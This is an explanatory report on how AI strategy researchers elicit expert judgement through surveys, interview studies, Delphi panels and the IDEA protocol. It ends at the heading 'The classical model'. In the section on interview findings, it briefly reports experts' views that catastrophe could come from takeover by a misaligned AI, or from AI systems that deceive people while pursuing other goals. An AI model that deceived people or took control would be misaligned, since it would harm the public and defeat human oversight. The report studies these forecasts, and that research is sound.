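# Expert elicitation in AI strategy and forecasting research

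## What is expert elicitation, and why does AI research lean on it?

Expert elicitation is any planned procedure for drawing out what specialists know or believe, in words or in numbers. Regulators and scientists use it when they have to make a decision before better data is available. Engineers have used it to estimate accident risks at nuclear plants, and climate scientists to estimate how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. AI strategy is the study of where artificial intelligence is heading and what governments and companies should do about it. Researchers in this field use expert elicitation for questions such as when machines will be able to do all human work, or how likely an AI catastrophe is.

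Definitions of expert elicitation vary in breadth. The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), a guide by US Environmental Protection Agency staff, reserves the term for formal procedures that produce quantities, usually probabilities. It also excludes value judgments. For example, experts estimate how many deaths a pollutant causes, while officials decide how much to spend on preventing them. Knol and colleagues, quoted in *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, include any structured consultation that makes explicit the "published and unpublished knowledge and wisdom of experts". This broader definition suits AI strategy, where researchers interview people for their arguments as well as asking them for probabilities.

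Neither version produces new measurements. The EPA task force stresses that elicitation describes the existing state of knowledge, including its uncertainty, and that only research can reduce that uncertainty.

A question also has to be clear enough to have an answer. The task force recommends a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who knew the entire past and future could answer it without asking what it meant. "What is the concentration of lead in the soil at my home?" fails, because the clairvoyant would need to know how deep to look, whether to count the soil under the paving, and on which day. Questions about AI can fail just as easily. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked one group of researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It asked another group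 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same person could reasonably give dates decades apart for these two milestones.

### The main forms

The forms of elicitation that AI researchers use most differ in whether experts answer in words or numbers and whether they learn what other experts think before giving their final answers.

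| Form | What experts give | Contact between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Mostly words | None |
| Mass survey | Mostly numbers | None |
| Delphi panel | Numbers, often with written reasons | Anonymous, through an organiser who passes answers round |
| Forecasting tournament | Numbers | Varies: some entrants work alone, some in teams |
| Standing panel | Mostly numbers, at regular intervals | Usually little |

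In a forecasting tournament, entrants answer many questions that will soon be resolved and are ranked by accuracy. In a standing panel, researchers survey the same people repeatedly, so that changes in the results reflect changes in their views rather than in who replied.

Asking experts for numbers reveals disagreement that words hide. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides by Morgan, an engineer who has run many such studies, describes a scientific advisory committee whose members put probabilities on the words "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability that a member would still call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude across the committee, and the ranges for the two words overlapped. Experts still need words to explain their reasons, but *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* (Bolger and Wright, 2016) points out that they often have no access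 to the mental process behind a judgement, so they can give a good estimate but a poor account of how they reached it.

Asking experts separately gives the fullest picture of how much a field disagrees. Experts who confer can pool their evidence and agree on what the question means, but a forceful member can sway the others, and the wish for consensus tends to make the final range too narrow.

Real studies mix these forms. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD project that tried to establish which questions AI could answer in tests written for people. In its 2016 pilot, computer scientists met in person for two days to work through 113 questions from an adult skills test. This was expensive and left little time for private reflection, so most later studies combined an individual survey with a three-hour online meeting.

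### Why AI researchers use it

According to the EPA task force, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the longest experience of elicitation in the federal government. The Commission considers the method when researchers cannot reasonably get data, when the uncertainties are large, or when several theories fit the facts equally well. All three conditions apply to forecasts of advanced AI.

The events being forecast often have no precedent. No society has automated all its work, for example, so forecasters have no past frequency to use. Bolger and Wright argue that past data help less as the horizon lengthens, and less still when conditions are unstable. Benchmarks (standard test sets for AI systems) provide plenty of scores, but few on the questions that matter to strategists. Baret and colleagues found that benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks, miss skills that matter in people, and often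 allow no comparison with human performance. Someone therefore has to judge what a rising score means for jobs or security.

Experts also have unpublished knowledge. Researchers rarely publish the approaches that failed, and the companies that build the largest systems keep much of what they learn private for commercial and security reasons. For an outsider who wants to know what a laboratory expects of its next system, the best option may be to ask someone who works there, though that person may not be free to answer.

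### Are there any experts to ask?

Morgan's first caution is that elicitation requires a topic on which some people have predictive expertise, which even extensive knowledge of a subject may not provide. Nobody has a track record with a technology that does not yet exist. Morgan is most doubtful about elicitation when individual and social behaviour decides the outcome. The arrival date of HLMI depends partly on such behaviour, through investment and regulation, as well as on algorithms.

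Bolger and Wright's explanation is that people learn to judge uncertainty well when the task resembles their daily work and they can learn from its results. A machine learning researcher soon finds out whether an experiment worked, but has had no such feedback on forecasts of HLMI, except when the predicted date passed and HLMI had not arrived. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts agreed about who was good, but these reputations were a poor guide to who did well. According to Gruetzemacher's *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a 2012 comparison by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that expert predictions about AI contradicted one another and were no better than those of non-experts.

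How much damage this does depends on the question. The capabilities of current systems are a matter of fact, though the facts are scattered across many subfields, and Baret and colleagues treat them as knowable. People in the field plausibly also have some advantage in forecasting the next year or two. The case for such an advantage is much weaker over decades. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead in world politics, describes a debate between sceptics, who expect such forecasting to become hopeless quickly, and "meliorists", who expect pockets of predictability. Even the meliorists are pessimistic enough that the study aimed only for a proof of concept.

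Defenders of elicitation reply that decision-makers will rely on somebody's judgement anyway, and that a formal procedure at least opens the judgement and its reasons to criticism. That seems right, but it is a reason to record beliefs, not to trust them. In its 2003 comments on plans for formal probability analysis in US regulation, the American Bar Association warned of a "false sense of precision" where the underlying science is too uncertain. A single elicited year for HLMI is open to the same criticism. A wide spread of years is more defensible because it shows that experts don't know when HLMI will arrive.

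### Early history

The RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, ran one of the first formal expert elicitations. In a November 1951 study, RAND used a questionnaire to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The answers ranged from 167 to more than twice that.

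Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, gives its three features: answers are anonymous, participants see a summary of each round before the next, and a statistic expresses the group's opinion. In most of Dalkey's experiments opinions converged from round to round, but convergence doesn't show that the opinions are accurate. RAND also published Sackman (1974), *Delphi Assessment*, which criticised conventional Delphi as unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and called for rigorous questionnaires instead. Roger Cooke, a later theorist of elicitation, blamed many of the standard complaints on improper use of the method, according to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*.

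A second line of work came out of decision theory. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that a rational person's choices can reveal a unique set of probabilities, which gave personal belief a mathematical basis. Decision analysts were running formal elicitations by the early 1970s, and the EPA began using them for air pollution later that decade. Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) added a check on the experts, who answer test questions with known answers and have their judgments weighted by how well they do.

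Polls about AI began almost as early. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. According to *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that now runs large surveys of its own, roughly a third of them expected machines with human-level intelligence in 20 years, another third in 50 years, and the rest later still. The first two dates have passed. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on the question for the next three decades. Surveys then became more common, and Zhang and colleagues counted 19.

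### How to read and score a forecast

An expert who is unsure of a date or an amount can give several points on a probability curve, called quantiles, instead of one best guess. The 10% quantile for HLMI is the year by which the expert thinks there is a 10% chance that it will exist, and the 50% quantile is the median.

Morgan shows how an interviewer gets such a curve from a colleague who often drives to the airport. The interviewer first asks for the extremes. The colleague says the longest possible drive is 45 minutes, then remembers one that took 60, and settles on 65 after some prodding. The colleague puts the shortest at 25 to 30 minutes. The interviewer then asks about times in between, and the colleague gives a 98% chance of arriving in under 60 minutes and a 65% chance of needing more than 40. The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, because people who give one early tend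 to stick to it.

With a group, "median" has a second meaning, the middle answer among many people, and reports on AI timelines often conflate the two. Zhang and colleagues give 2060 as the year with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. To get that date, they fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and then built a typical curve from the medians of the fitted parameters, and many respondents would not endorse the resulting curve.

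A survey result also depends on its sampling frame, the list of people from which the respondents come. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. Of these, 524 replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts. The frame excludes everyone who did not publish there, including engineers whose employers keep their work secret. For small expert panels, Morgan instead picks people to cover every major school of thought, however few its followers. With either method, the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

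Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, since anyone who knows that it rains on a third of days can forecast a one-third chance of rain every morning and be well calibrated. Good forecasts also give probabilities near 0% or 100% where the evidence allows.

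The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the result:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives 80% to each of ten events. If eight happen, the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If only six happen, it rises to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anybody can get by answering 50% every time. (Some studies add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

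Tournament organisers use such scores to find superforecasters, generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Their records come from questions that resolved within months or a few years. No one knows whether the skill carries over to AI several decades out, because a forecast of HLMI by 2060 cannot be scored until HLMI is developed or 2060 has passed.

### Common biases

Overconfidence is the best documented fault. Morgan collects 21 studies, with over 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 5% to 55% of the time, depending on the study. Training has only modestly improved ranges of this kind.

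Anchoring means that people's estimates shift toward the first number they hear. In one experiment that the EPA task force describes, people estimated yearly deaths from various causes after hearing either that car accidents killed 50,000 or that electrocution killed 1,000, and their estimates shifted with the figure they had heard. Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so people overestimate rare, well-publicised causes of death and underestimate ordinary ones. A striking product demonstration the week before a survey could similarly bias AI forecasts.

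Delphi keeps experts anonymous to one another because group pressure makes people move towards a dominant colleague or an emerging majority without any new evidence. The EPA task force also lists motivational bias, where experts have a stake in the answer. Anonymity among colleagues does little to reduce this bias, and many of the people who know most about AI work for or own shares in the companies whose progress they are forecasting.

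## How is an interview study of AI experts carried out?

Researchers who interview AI experts usually hold semi-structured interviews, in which they follow a prepared list of questions but also pursue other topics that come up. Afterwards they compare the transcripts, look for themes that several experts raised, and report these with quotations.

*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarises interviews that AI Impacts held in 2019 with five researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), written for the safety research organisation FAR AI, reports on 17 interviews with safety experts. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers and engineers how much of their own research and development (R&D) work AI could take over.

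For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 people similar questions. They use ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation", to mean systems that contribute meaningfully to the development of the most advanced models. Some people expect such systems to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last one did, until the process no longer needs humans.

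| Study | Interviewees | Selection | Date and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal | 5 | Prominent researchers, relatively optimistic about safety | 2019; length not given |
| McLean | 17 | Varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority, ease of contact | March 2023 to February 2024; length not given |
| Owen | 8 | Publications, existing contacts, referrals | Published August 2024; one hour |
| Field and colleagues | 25 | Publications, workshops, contacts, referrals | August and September 2025; 40 to 60 minutes |

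All four are small next to the 97 interviews that Vael Gates held with AI researchers.

### Choosing a question and finding people

An interview lasts about an hour, so the question has to be one that can be covered in that time. AI Impacts started with the narrow question of why some researchers expect AI to be safe by default. The conversations then spread to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, whether current techniques could produce it, and what safety researchers should work on. Letting the conversation widen turns up new material but makes the answers harder to compare. McLean asked broad questions from the start, such as whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. People interpreted these differently, so they often answered slightly different questions.

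Researchers' predictions of when AI would automate all of their work already ranged from years to centuries, according to Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Another survey of predicted dates would have added little, so Owen interviewed researchers to find out where and why they disagreed.

The next step is recruitment, which probably shapes the results more than any other step. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, or 14%. They found seven of these through literature searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, which means asking each interviewee to suggest others. Snowball samples tend to stay within one circle of acquaintances, so the interviewer asked interviewees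 to suggest people who might disagree with them.

People who think the subject is silly are unlikely to publish on it or attend a workshop about it, and may well ignore an invitation to be interviewed. Response rates in these studies are often low. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular invited 30 senior experts to scoping interviews, and five took part.

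An interview sample can leave out people whom the interviewees discuss. McLean approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential safety organisation known for its pessimism, but nobody was available. Many of the 17 interviewees criticised MIRI, and nobody from the organisation could reply. One interviewee, Evan Hubinger, did defend its early theoretical work because no capable models existed to experiment on at the time. All 17 also accepted, at least to some degree, that AI poses an existential risk.

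### Consent and attribution

Before the interview, the interviewer agrees with each person on recording, publication and the use of names. AI Impacts published *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) as a full transcript under Shah's name, with his permission. McLean also names the speakers of most quotations. When speakers are named, readers can take their background and employer into account, and if the full transcript is published, readers can check the summary against it.

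People interviewed under their own names may hold back, especially about their employers. Some of McLean's interviewees pointed out that researchers at the big AI companies have contracts that limit what they can say, in some cases for life.

Field and colleagues made participants anonymous by default. Before the first question, the interviewer read out a script telling participants that they could skip any question, that they were speaking for themselves and not for their organisation, and that they had 48 hours to change their answers or withdraw. The interviewer also promised to identify them in quotations only by a participant number and a general job description.

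Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small field, where colleagues may recognise an opinion or a turn of phrase. The write-up can also reveal identifying details. The study's table of participants describes one person only as a PhD student, but an appendix names that student's university. The student may have agreed to this, since participants could ask to have their transcripts made public. Interviewees can also prevent findings from being published by refusing consent.

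### Writing the question guide

Owen's interview guide started with what participants knew best. After a five-minute introduction, they described a typical day's work (10 to 20 minutes), then discussed which of those tasks AI might automate within five years, and why (10 to 20 minutes). Owen then showed them two test tasks for AI systems (20 to 40 minutes) and asked how they would design such tests themselves (5 to 20 minutes). The upper limits add up to 105 minutes for a one-hour interview, so long early answers left less time for later questions.

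The order of the questions can influence the answers. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of how AI developers in Europe see privacy risks, the interviewers asked developers to name risks in their own words before showing them a list. If the interviewers had shown the list first, they could not have told which risks the developers already had in mind.

Field and colleagues had 14 core questions. They began by asking openly how participants expected AI to accelerate AI research. In the fourth question, they asked participants to compare their own view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year. The fifth question was about a positive feedback loop and the sixth about an intelligence explosion. Only the tenth and eleventh were about risks and how they compared with other risks from AI. By then participants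 had spent much of the interview on the most dramatic version of the subject, which may have raised the level of worry they reported. The interview guide offered some protection against this. Its definition of ASARA was deliberately loose so that participants could describe their own scenario, and in the question about an intelligence explosion, participants were also asked whether they were sceptical of any part of it.

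Pilot interviews are an easy way to find bad questions. The privacy researchers held two to look for ambiguities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a large Delphi study, had six experts think aloud while they filled in the questionnaire, and then revised the questionnaire's thresholds for risk severity. McLean instead changed the questions gradually as participants commented on them. This probably improved the later interviews, but it means early and late answers are not strictly comparable.

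### Interviewing and transcribing

An interviewer with a well-written guide can still ask leading questions on the spot. The Shah transcript shows how easily this happens, partly because the interviewers were open about it. Bergal began by telling Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, that the team hadn't really planned how to talk to people.

Shah argued that more capable AI systems would use concepts similar to human ones, making the systems easier to understand, and gave examples such as deception and motivation. Robert Long, another interviewer, suggested objects, causes and agents, then apologised for not letting Shah list the examples. Shah agreed that causality and objects belonged on the list, but we can't know whether he would have thought of those two himself.

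Later Bergal warned that she was about to put words in Shah's mouth and restated his argument. He agreed, but wasn't sure about the part that tied it to a network's architecture. Restating an argument is a good way to check that you have understood it, but tired or polite interviewees may say yes even if they don't fully agree. A full transcript at least lets readers see who said what.

Many of McLean's interviewees were very uncertain about the future, and McLean often had to push them to say anything concrete, for example by asking for a plausible-sounding story. A story that people invent on request is weaker evidence of what they believe than one they bring up themselves, but the two can look the same in a summary.

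Most teams now transcribe with software. Field and colleagues used Whisper and Otter.AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks with six expert interviews, corrected its automatic transcripts by hand and machine-translated the interviews that were not in English. An error in transcription or translation can change what a person appears to think. For example, a missed "not" is easy to overlook if the sentence still makes sense without it.

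The RAND and Irregular team took structured notes instead of recording the interviews. People may speak more freely when they aren't recorded. But notes contain only what seemed important at the time, and nobody can check them against a recording later.

### Coding answers and checking quotations

In interview research, coding means tagging passages with short labels and grouping the labels into themes. Owen looked for themes in the answers to each question, then reread the transcripts several times to find them elsewhere. Field drew up codes after reading the transcripts instead of starting from a fixed list. This approach can pick up unexpected themes, but the coder's own expectations can also influence the codes. Researchers usually check for this by having a second person code the same material and measuring how often the two agree. Field coded alone and acknowledges in the paper that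 the study has no measure of agreement.

To make its charts, the team gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to extract relevant quotations and assign a category. For the question of whether companies would release models that can do AI research, the categories were "no clear position", "internal use only", "uncertain or conditional", and "public release". The team used the same instructions for every transcript, which is an advantage over a human coder who tires or changes their mind. But the team doesn't report comparing Claude's categories with a person's, so the error rate is unknown.

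The results on this question show how much a count can depend on how answers are coded. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced systems increasingly for internal use. In the results section, 20 participants addressed the question clearly: ten expected internal use, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Even counting the mixed answers as internal use gives only 16. The word "increasingly" may account for some of the gap, since a person can expect a shift towards internal use without expecting companies to keep everything private. Still, the abstract alone gives a stronger impression than the chart supports.

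McLean's coding was looser, and McLean is open about this. One chart shows how many breakthroughs as big as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) interviewees thought human-level AI would need. McLean asked only some of them and inferred the other answers from "the vibe of the conversation". Elsewhere, McLean says six people raised a theme, then refers to them as "those 7".

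Editing can change what a quotation means. Owen edited quotations for clarity and marked larger cuts with brackets, but removed fillers, repetition and modifiers such as "very" without marking them. Removing an "um" does no harm, but cutting "very" from "very unlikely" weakens the claim. The choice of quotations can also mislead readers, because the liveliest remark is rarely the most typical. The Delphi study on AI risks had a written rule that each excerpt must reflect a pattern across several experts, add something that other excerpts lacked, name something concrete and be clear.

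Field and colleagues also let participants review their quotations before publication. This catches transcription errors and details that could identify someone. It also lets participants tone down remarks they regret, so the published version may be more cautious than the conversation.

### What the four studies found

The optimists of 2019 mostly believed that AI would develop gradually enough for people to fix problems as they appeared. All five doubted that capability would jump suddenly. Shah very roughly estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He gave about a 50% chance of AGI within two decades.

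McLean found more disagreement among safety experts than expected. Seven people thought the first human-level AI would resemble today's large language models, with some additions, while four expected something quite different. The most common account of how a catastrophe could happen was takeover by a misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected. When asked about the safety movement's mistakes, nine people said it relied too much on abstract argument and eight said it was too insular.

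Owen's eight participants disagreed about how quickly AI would automate their work. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on research. One of the pessimists estimated that an assistant could raise productivity by at most 20% to 50%. All eight expected AI to take over coding and debugging well before it could come up with hypotheses or interpret results.

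Participants interviewed by Field and colleagues a year later gave a similar order. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants were split on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent.

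The finding discussed most in the paper is that researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The groups were small, with seven current company researchers and nine academics. Five of the academics were PhD students and only three were professors, so the divide could partly reflect seniority. One of the professors saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

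Later events don't settle whether the divide is real. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Some prominent academics therefore take the idea seriously, but a list of co-authors can't show what the average academic thinks. According to The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the researcher who conducted the ASARA interviews, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have since signed a statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. Because they chose to sign, their number doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

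### Which expectations have been tested?

Owen's interviewees were looking ahead to 2029, but the evidence so far favours the optimists on engineering. By the time of the ASARA interviews a year later, researchers were already using coding agents such as Claude Code, and they described systems that could handle software tasks of one to two hours. In May 2026, Clark concluded from public information in *Import AI 455* that everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development was in place. He was less sure about creative research ideas, but thought models might become good enough at them if current trends continued. This matches the order that all eight interviewees predicted in 2024. Clark's conclusion counts against the two who expected little effect, but he co-founded Anthropic, and he was giving a judgement rather than measuring productivity.

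One of McLean's interviewees, Richard Ngo, expected AI to be extremely good at short tasks long before it could manage long ones. Models at the time could solve a five-minute maths puzzle but could not write a maths textbook. Models have since progressed to tasks of an hour or two, which fits his account. In the same study, Adam Gleave asked whether skills learned on short tasks would carry over to longer ones. This progress partly answers his question, but it provides little evidence about projects that take people months.

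Much of what the 2019 group said can't be judged yet. The two decades Shah spoke about don't end until 2039. He expected the path to AGI to involve training on a huge variety of tasks, and the language models that now dominate the field fit that description. His main claim is that people will notice dangerous faults and properly fix them in time. That claim concerns systems more capable than those he could observe, so success with weaker systems would support it only indirectly.

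### What a questionnaire would have missed

A questionnaire would have shown only that the two pessimists in Owen's study expected little automation. The interviews revealed that they may have expected much the same progress in AI capabilities as their colleagues, but differed on whether those capabilities would help. One thought that researchers come to understand a new experiment partly by writing the code themselves, so handing it to an agent would save less than it seems. A study of how researchers work with agents might change that person's mind, but better benchmark scores would not.

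Bergal noted that much of the optimists' reasoning did not rest on technical knowledge of the safety problems, although most of them were technical researchers. Several relied on claims about how people behave, for example that AI researchers will stop and repair a faulty system instead of patching it and releasing it again. Bergal suggested that economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge some of these claims. A questionnaire that collected only probabilities would not have revealed this reasoning or whom to ask about it next.

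Interviews also bring out differences in definition that could go unnoticed on a form, where two people who mean different things can tick the same box. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often disliked this definition and answered a question of their own instead. When Shah said that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, it took several exchanges to establish what he meant. Bergal had in mind a system that deliberately misleads people, and suggested that an AI might cause a disaster without modelling humans at all. Shah replied that people would switch such a system off. The published transcript contains a note that he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours.

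Interviewees can also raise subjects that nobody thought to ask about. All five of AI Impacts' interviewees complained, without prompting, that people with different views on AI risk didn't engage enough with one another's arguments. Several of Owen's participants stressed communication between colleagues, and one described a large spreadsheet for scheduling experiments, a task that rarely appears in papers about AI research.

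An academic in the ASARA study said that talking about an intelligence explosion at a university risks making you look like "a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. If they are right, some academics may understate their interest in the subject in surveys, especially if colleagues could identify them.

Interviewers can keep asking why, so interviews are also a good way to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. Field and colleagues often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind. One company researcher pointed to the length of tasks AI can complete, which had been doubling roughly every four months, and thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. At that rate, AI would reach them around spring 2027, a prediction specific enough to check.

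### How to read "12 of 17 said"

McLean explains that in these counts, "N respondents held view X" means that at least N held it and thought it important enough to mention. The others may never have discussed it. For example, three people opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it. McLean doesn't know what the other 13 thought, so it would be wrong to call them undecided.

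Even when every participant answers a question, the sample limits what we can infer about the field from a count of the answers. If the 25 ASARA participants had been a random sample of AI researchers, finding 20 who rank automated AI research among the worst risks would be compatible with a true share of about 60% to 90%. They weren't a random sample, and that could affect the result much more. If none of the 157 people who were invited but not interviewed shared the view, the true share among the 182 invited would be 11%. If all of them did, it would be 97%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the interviews themselves can't narrow the range.

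Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus, but people repeat counts more readily than caveats. Lermen (2026) cites the 20 out of 25 next to predictions from AI companies and describes the participants as leading researchers from industry and academia, so readers could easily conclude that four in five leading researchers agree. Journalists may leave out even the number of people interviewed, as in a sentence in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* which says that AI progress could speed up by a factor of two to 20, according to research based on interviews. That number can be as small as five, as it was in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, another interview study on this question.

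Defenders of the method answer that interviews are for finding hypotheses, and that anyone who wants to measure frequencies should run a survey. *Expert Assessment* says that its six interviews illustrate mechanisms and do not establish how common anything is. RAND and Irregular used their five interviews to help draw up a preliminary list of 60 possible security projects. A small, hand-picked sample is fine for these purposes, and one unusual interviewee can be more useful than ten typical ones.

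This is a good defence as long as researchers keep to it, which they don't always do. Owen writes that eight interviews give a sense of "which opinions are more prevalent", but eight people recruited partly through existing contacts can't show that.

Some teams combine interviews with a survey. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) pairs a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics with 17 interviews. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on consultations with 42 professionals and a later questionnaire given to 44, 29 of whom had already been consulted. A questionnaire given mostly to the same people can measure their views, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone else agrees.

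The hypothesis that AI experts at companies and universities hold different views is worth testing properly. Researchers would need to ask random samples of both groups the same neutral questions and compare people of similar seniority. They would also need to guarantee anonymity, in case academics keep quiet about an intelligence explosion for fear of looking foolish.

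## How do structured protocols turn several experts' judgements into one estimate?

Experts can give different opinions in interviews, but someone who has to set a budget or write a regulation usually wants one estimate. Structured protocols set fixed steps for asking experts, giving them feedback and combining their answers. Their designers mainly want to limit overconfidence and group pressure.

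Experts' answers can be combined by discussion or by formula, which Baret and colleagues call behavioural and mathematical aggregation. In a discussion, people who know little about a question can defer to those who know more, but groups can also talk themselves into overconfidence or extreme positions. A formula avoids these problems and is easy to check, but it treats an expert who misread the question like any other. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol combine some exchange between experts with a formula. Roger Cooke's classical model relies on a formula.

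### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, each expert answers the same questionnaire alone. The organiser then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the spread, often with anonymous reasons for the highest and lowest answers. Each expert can revise their answers. The organiser repeats this until the experts agree or their answers stop changing, and usually reports the final median.

Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still see what the majority thinks. Suppose four experts put the chance of some event at about 10% and a fifth puts it at 60%. If the organiser passes on the fifth expert's reasons, the others may learn something and raise their estimates. If the organiser passes on only the numbers, the fifth expert may drop to 20% only because the others disagree. The panel's answers would then be closer together, though nobody had learned anything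 about the event.

Delphi does less to reduce overconfidence. In its classic form, experts give one best estimate for each quantity, so the organiser sees how much they disagree but not how unsure each one is. For example, five experts who all answer "2040" may each think 2070 is almost as likely.

The method also depends on experts being willing to answer again. In the OECD project on AI and human tests, Baret and colleagues invited the computer scientists to revise their ratings after a group discussion, and none of them did. Several had said during the meeting how they would change their ratings, so the organisers had to supplement the survey results with comments from the meeting. The experts had already worked through a long list of test questions, which probably made a second pass unappealing.

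### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first research each question and answer it privately. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them with a facilitator's help, and answer privately again. The organiser averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the protocol on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef.

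For a quantity, each expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

As in Morgan's airport example, experts give the extremes first. They choose their own confidence level because this makes people less overconfident than asking everyone for, say, an 80% range, according to earlier research cited by Hemming and colleagues.

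As a result, one expert's range may be a 60% range and another's a 90% range. To compare them, the organiser rescales each range to a common level:

$$L = b - (b - l)\,\frac{j}{m} \qquad\qquad U = b + (u - b)\,\frac{j}{m}$$

Here $b$ is the best guess, $l$ and $u$ are the expert's lowest and highest values, $m$ is the expert's confidence and $j$ is the common level. $L$ and $U$ are the rescaled limits.

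Suppose an expert is estimating what share of a region's reefs will bleach next year. The best guess is 20%, the range is 10% to 40%, and the expert is 60% confident in that range. Rescaling to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, or 1.33. The lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 1.33 = 6.7%, and the upper limit becomes 20 + 20 × 1.33 = 46.7%. If the expert had been only 30% confident, the lower limit would have been −6.7%, which the organiser would have raised to zero.

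The formula assumes, purely for convenience, that ranges widen in proportion to confidence. Hemming and colleagues report that fitting proper probability curves made little difference to the charts or the discussions that followed. Participants see their rescaled ranges and can use the second round to change any that don't match what they believe. When the question is how likely a one-off event is, IDEA users normally drop the fourth question, because nobody can later observe the true probability and check whether it fell inside the range.

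In the reef study, discussion helped participants correct mistakes in their first answers. For one question, they estimated how many coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef. One participant had answered 60, and realised during the discussion that the answer should have been 0.6. Another had thought the reef was closer to a different town, and lowered their best guess to 4. The divers counted 0.14 per tow. The first answers to two of the 14 questions also varied so much that the facilitator noticed the questions were ambiguous. If the organisers had averaged the first answers, the estimates would have included all these mistakes.

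A confident speaker can still sway an IDEA discussion, but everyone gives their final answer in private. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a project that used IDEA to predict whether social science findings would hold up when repeated. It cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, which is a good reason not to let the most confident person settle the answer. AI researchers have adopted the protocol too. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) follow it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

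### The classical model

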